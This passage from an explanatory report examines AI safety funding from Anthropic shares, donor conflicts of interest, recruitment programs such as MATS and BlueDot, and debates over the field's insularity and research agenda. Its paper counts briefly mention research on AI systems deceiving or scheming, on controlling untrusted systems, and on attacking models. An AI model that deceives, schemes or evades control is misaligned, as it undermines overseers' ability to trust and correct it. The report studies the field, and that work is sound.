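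Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will then use donor-advised funds, accounts in which a donor immediately gives up the money and gets the tax deduction but can recommend the recipients later. US law sets no general deadline for paying out the money, so a working charity may not receive it until years after the donor gives it up.

### The Public Benefit Fund

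Anthropic separately committed 5% of its own shares to a new Public Benefit Fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Its filing eight days later recorded a contribution of about 847 million shares, worth $70 billion at the offer price. The announcement had made the commitment subject to stockholder approval, but Token Runner found no mention of a vote in the filing.

The board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises by half, starting from the offer price. The first milestone is $124.50, which is 1.5 times the $83 offer price. The share price must close above that level on at least 90 of 120 trading days, and the board can still decide to add nothing.

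The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a foundation. Until the board approves a governance structure, Anthropic's directors decide what the fund pays out and may sell its shares. A safety group that took money from the fund would in effect be taking it from Anthropic. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving. It has suggested large donations to nonprofits, or direct payments to groups such as workers who lose their jobs to AI, but has not committed to either.

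Anthropic says the fund, the founders' pledge and the employee program together cover roughly 20% of its shares. The fund is 5% and the founders' pledge works out at about 8%, which leaves about 7% for employees' gifts and the match. At the offer price, that would be about $100 billion, but the 20% is a round figure, and a small error in it would change the result by tens of billions.

### Can safety groups judge a company whose shares fund them?

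Critics compare the coming donations to a drug company paying for the institute that tests its drugs. The researchers may be honest and the drugs may be good, but an institute that needs the money will find it harder to report that a drug doesn't work. Safety groups test Anthropic's models, comment on its safety policies and advise governments on how to regulate it. If they depend on money from its shares, a finding that hurt the company could also reduce their budgets.

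Donations from Anthropic employees could influence which AI safety groups grow, even if no donor asks for a favorable result. People who take jobs at Anthropic mostly believe that a safety-minded company should build advanced AI, and their colleagues are likely to reinforce that belief. They may sincerely prefer groups that help companies test models over groups that want governments to stop companies from building them, and the first kind of group would then grow faster. Results in this field are hard to measure, so donors would have to ask experts whether that group's work was better, and many of the experts work at AI companies or for groups that the same donors fund.

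Defenders answer that Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees will not act as one funder, because they have different views on politics and on the company itself. Some may give to Anthropic's critics because they take the danger seriously. Hundreds of new donors could also give safety groups an alternative to Coefficient Giving. Berger, its chief executive, expects plenty of room for other organizations and said in a public discussion that he did not expect his own to be "overwhelmingly dominant".

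A hundred Anthropic employees who donate may disagree about which research is promising. Their judgments are partly independent, so a group rejected by one may find support from another. But having more donors does not remove their shared financial interest in Anthropic, because all of them become poorer if its shares fall.

Much of the money will also go to other causes. Nonprofits that work on extreme poverty and animal welfare are preparing for large gifts, and the founders' pledge doesn't reserve any money for AI. This is a good reason to doubt that $112 billion is about to reach AI safety, but the worry about dependence largely remains because the field is so small compared with the pledge. Giving the field 1.7% of the pledge in a year would match all the philanthropic money that Manifund expects for 2026. If the founders gave 90% of the pledge to other causes, the remaining $11.2 billion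 would still last for six years at that rate.

There is some evidence that taking money tied to Anthropic does not make a group agree with the company. Moskovitz's 2026 gift to MIRI went to a group that wants governments to suspend the kind of research Anthropic does. He had already given up his personal stake, though, so he had less to lose than an employee would. Relations between the company and the movement have also worsened. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split with safety advocates who had helped create the company. But the split came before most employees could donate their shares, and a group may find it harder to criticize Anthropic once its payroll depends on their donations.

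The clearest safeguards so far, such as Coefficient Giving's promise to donate its AI shares, come from donors. METR, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free computing credits. This rule does not by itself cover gifts from the companies' employees, and few recipients seem to have published a policy on such gifts.

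A charity could also sell donated shares as soon as it is allowed to. Anthropic uses non-voting stock for the match, but this stock generally converts to ordinary shares when an unrelated buyer acquires it, so charities should be able to find buyers. After the sale, a charity would no longer lose money on those shares if its findings hurt Anthropic's share price, but it would still need to ask the same employees for next year's budget.

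## Recruitment into AI safety and the dispute over its research agenda

AI safety grew partly because donors paid to train people for it. Many of the people who teach, hire and fund newcomers know one another through effective altruism, and critics argue that these ties narrow the range of problems researchers study.

### From reading group to job

Many recruits begin in a student group or an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, which teaches such courses, started in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. It says that 400 people took part in its first AI safety course in 2022 and that it had trained more than 10,000 people by 2026, some of them in biosecurity. Donors pay for the teaching, and BlueDot has raised $71 million. A recruit may then turn to 80,000 Hours, an EA organization that gives free, donor-funded advice on careers it thinks do the most good.

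The next step is often a research fellowship. The best known is MATS, which pairs about 120 fellows per cohort with about 100 mentors. Around 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, according to MATS (2026), so roughly one in eighteen got a place. Fellows in the autumn cohort receive $5,000 a month, housing, and $8,000 a month for computing. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that a small circle of EA-aligned donors provides a sizable part of the money for MATS and similar programs. People interested in policy can apply to GovAI, an AI governance research center. It had a record 74 people in its three-month fellowships, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

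After a fellowship, some recruits live on grants, such as the $20,000 to $200,000 that BlueDot Impact offers to people who want to leave their jobs to work on AI safety. Others join nonprofits, which mostly depend on the same donors, or AI companies, which pay their own staff. Philanthropists therefore provide most of the funding until a recruit takes a job at a company or in government.

The programs report good results. BlueDot Impact says that hundreds of its graduates work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, though a job at Anthropic need not involve safety. *Field Building Analysis*, an online overview, reports that 37% of BlueDot's 2022 participants work full-time in AI safety. In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, Gil et al., 2024) found that 68% had published alignment research and that 78% gave MATS at least part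 of the credit for their publication. It also lists three alumni who were working on making AI more capable, including two at Anthropic who worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model.

None of these figures measures counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. MATS picks people who already look likely to succeed. If 80% of its fellows worked in AI safety a year later, but so did 60% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place, the fellowship would account for only about 20 percentage points. Even that could be too high if some fellows took jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled. In a later survey, in 2025, 123 alumni chose to answer, and MATS warns that successful alumni were probably overrepresented and that their opinions of its effect are "not a controlled estimate". MATS began reviewing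 all applications centrally in 2026, which should make it easier to follow the people just above and just below the cutoff.

### What studies of the community have found

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that people interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk have merged into an "AI safety epistemic community", a network with shared values and ways of producing and judging knowledge. They examined web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The recruitment path fits their account, since a student can meet the same ideas, and often the same people, from the first reading group to the first job. But they did not compare this community in depth with others. Most fields have their own training, meetings and favorite questions, so their work cannot show that AI safety is unusually closed.

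Interviews give a better idea of why people join the field or stay out of it. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on 46 interviews with people in EA, existential risk research and transhumanism, and 15 more about AI safety. One computer science student had doubted EA's arguments about AI because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, which asks how much the lives of possible future people matter. A professor stayed out of AI safety because he expected to lose his ordinary academic funding and the ability to support his students. Funding influenced his choice of subject, as it does for people drawn to AI safety by EA money.

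The interviewees also disagreed among themselves. A researcher at Open Philanthropy described tension between the movement's leaders, who had turned toward existential risk, and other members. The interviews show that the community is less uniform than its critics suggest, but a sample of a few dozen people is too small to establish how common each view is. The 46 original interviews also ended in 2021, before ChatGPT brought many newcomers into the field.

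Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and mapped who had written papers with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two. The separation was weaker when they shuffled the labels or rewired the network at random, which suggests that chance doesn't explain it.

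But the 83% figure overstates how separate the two camps are. Roytburg and Miller left out the 78% of authors who had only one paper, and 51% of the rest had published on both safety and ethics. They also left out preprints, although many safety researchers publish their work as preprints or on forums such as LessWrong. Their definition of safety included technical work on reliability that has little to do with EA.

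Training in different methods may explain part of the gap. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to place less value on experiments and interviews with people, and to collaborate less across disciplines. Respondents said the main obstacles to research with human participants were a lack of time, money and access to participants. Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through a conference meant to bring the two camps together, so the wider field may be more divided than their sample.

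### What happened to the theoretical research?

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. AI safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers, and overtook AI ethics. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason and choose, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%. Work on attacking and constraining models, including trying to make them misbehave and training them to refuse harmful requests, rose from 18% of safety papers to 60%.

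Multiplying these shares by the yearly totals gives the approximate number of papers.

| Topic | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Understanding models | 19 (56%) | 417 (33%) |
| Attacking and constraining models | 6 (18%) | 770 (60%) |
| Agent foundations | 6 (18%) | 8 (1%) |
| Other | 3 (9%) | 87 (7%) |
| **All safety papers** | **34** | **1,282** |

Agent foundations stayed at a handful of papers while the other research areas grew. Silva calls the 2020 shares unstable because they rest on so few papers. A count of conference papers would also miss most of the work at MIRI, the organization best known for this research.

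Across all six years, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers Silva counted were mainly about deception by AI systems, control of untrusted systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. These topics cover the dangers EA donors talk about most. Either conference research has developed largely independently of those donors' priorities, or researchers on these topics publish elsewhere. The second explanation is at least partly true, because Silva excluded preprints, workshops and company reports.

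### The charge of a monoculture

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace EA, longtermism, transhumanism and several related movements back to eugenics, as Silva recounts. They see these ideologies as a single bundle behind both the race to build superhuman AI and the fear of it. Critics who share this view say that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, for example through biased decisions about health care or policing.

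Silva's counts give this charge mixed support. AI ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, so safety research did not displace ethics research at the conferences. But only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and no safety paper named Black communities. Part of this difference arises because Silva usually classified work on social bias as ethics. The charge looks stronger when applied to company policy. Most AI companies' frameworks for severe risks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are partial exceptions.

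The link to eugenics is weaker evidence about AI safety today. Even if some early transhumanists held repugnant views about intelligence, that would not show whether advanced AI is dangerous or which research would help.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a social scientist and former White House science adviser, called AI safety a "near-monoculture" in 2023. Campos and Schiff attribute this partly to the rationalists, whose shared blog, core texts and taste for quantitative reasoning shaped the field. Some researchers give newcomers little chance to challenge them. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked colleagues outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me," according to Transformer.

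How uniform the field looks also depends on who counts as a member. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that many safety researchers and organizations talk as if the field were narrower. The simple definition would include much of AI ethics, and the monoculture would be one part of a varied field.

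The philosopher David Thorstad worries more about money. He argues that EA donors' spending on institutes and prizes makes the topics they favor look more respectable and draws scholars toward them. The spending can also skew which opinions get published, even if everyone is honest. Suppose that 50 of 100 equally good researchers think AI could cause extinction and 50 don't. A funder that finds the worried ones more convincing supports 40 of them and 10 of the others. The funded field is now 80% worried, although nobody has changed their mind. A newcomer could easily mistake that 80% for the independent judgment of experts.

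Some people inside the movement complain instead that its main funder, Open Philanthropy, is too gentle with the AI companies. They say it avoided groups that wanted to stop the companies, preferred grantees who wouldn't cause controversy, and steered talent toward testing models and writing voluntary safety policies. Some of these critics ran projects that had lost its support, so they knew the funder well but also had a grievance. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, similarly blamed the popularity of one kind of interpretability research on Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Moskovitz's 2026 gift to MIRI is a partial counterexample to the complaint about funding.

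### What defenders answer

Defenders point out that the fear of AI is much older than EA. In a 1960 essay quoted by Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that "the dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines improved. Leading scientists outside the movement share the fear. Geoffrey Hinton, who began his research on neural networks decades before EA existed, has said that machines much smarter than people are a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are also worried, but Hinton is a clearer example of concern from outside EA because both of them took part in research that Open Philanthropy funded.

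These scientists are good evidence that people can come to fear advanced AI without EA's influence, but weaker evidence that EA donors chose the right research. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to study a model's inner workings or lobby for a ban.

Defenders also say that EA donors dominate because others wouldn't fund the work. Krueger recalls that until recently most academics dismissed research on existential risk from AI as "very fringe", and US federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that a small Canadian government program awarded $2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025, about 0.4% of what philanthropists gave that year by Manifund's count. The defenders' argument explains how one funder came to provide most of the philanthropic money, but it doesn't resolve Thorstad's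 worry, since a funder can skew a field without meaning to dominate it.

### One funder, shared beliefs or the companies' needs?

The AI safety agenda's main ideas are older than its large grants, which suggests that people's beliefs shaped it first. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had developed much of the field's vocabulary by the time Open Philanthropy began funding it. Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky was a critic before people already worried about AI won him over. Shared beliefs would also lead researchers to see what they expect to see. Transformer describes a paper that compares studies of "scheming" by AI systems to the ape language research of fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into their behavior. But funding also influences these beliefs, because someone may first hear the arguments, and come to sincerely believe them,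 in a course that EA donors paid for.

The needs of AI companies explain the timing of the growth in research on attacking and constraining models better than beliefs formed in the 2000s do. A company that sells a chatbot has to stop it from insulting customers or helping criminals, so this research should have grown after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Silva's count of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Companies can also discourage research that embarrasses them, and a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process affected which projects people were willing to start. Another explanation for the timing is that chatbots gave university researchers something new and easy to test, which many would have studied without any encouragement from a company. Silva recorded each paper's topic but not who employed its authors or funded the work, so the counts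 cannot separate these two causes.

If one funder's preferences set the agenda, topics should grow when it starts paying for them and shrink when it stops. Agent foundations' share collapsed after Open Philanthropy's last grant to MIRI in 2020, but MIRI had begun scaling back this research while the money was still coming in, and the number of conference papers barely changed. Conference papers on catastrophic risks are also scarce, which counts against the idea that EA donors control academic research.

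Their influence is probably much stronger among the nonprofits and independent researchers who depend on their money, and neither count of conference papers covers most of that work. A better test would compare the later careers of people Coefficient Giving turned down with those of similar people it funded. If those it rejected usually found other money and kept working on the same questions, the funder would have less power over the agenda than its critics think. If they changed topics or left the field, the critics would be right about the part of AI safety that is supposed to be independent of the companies. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.
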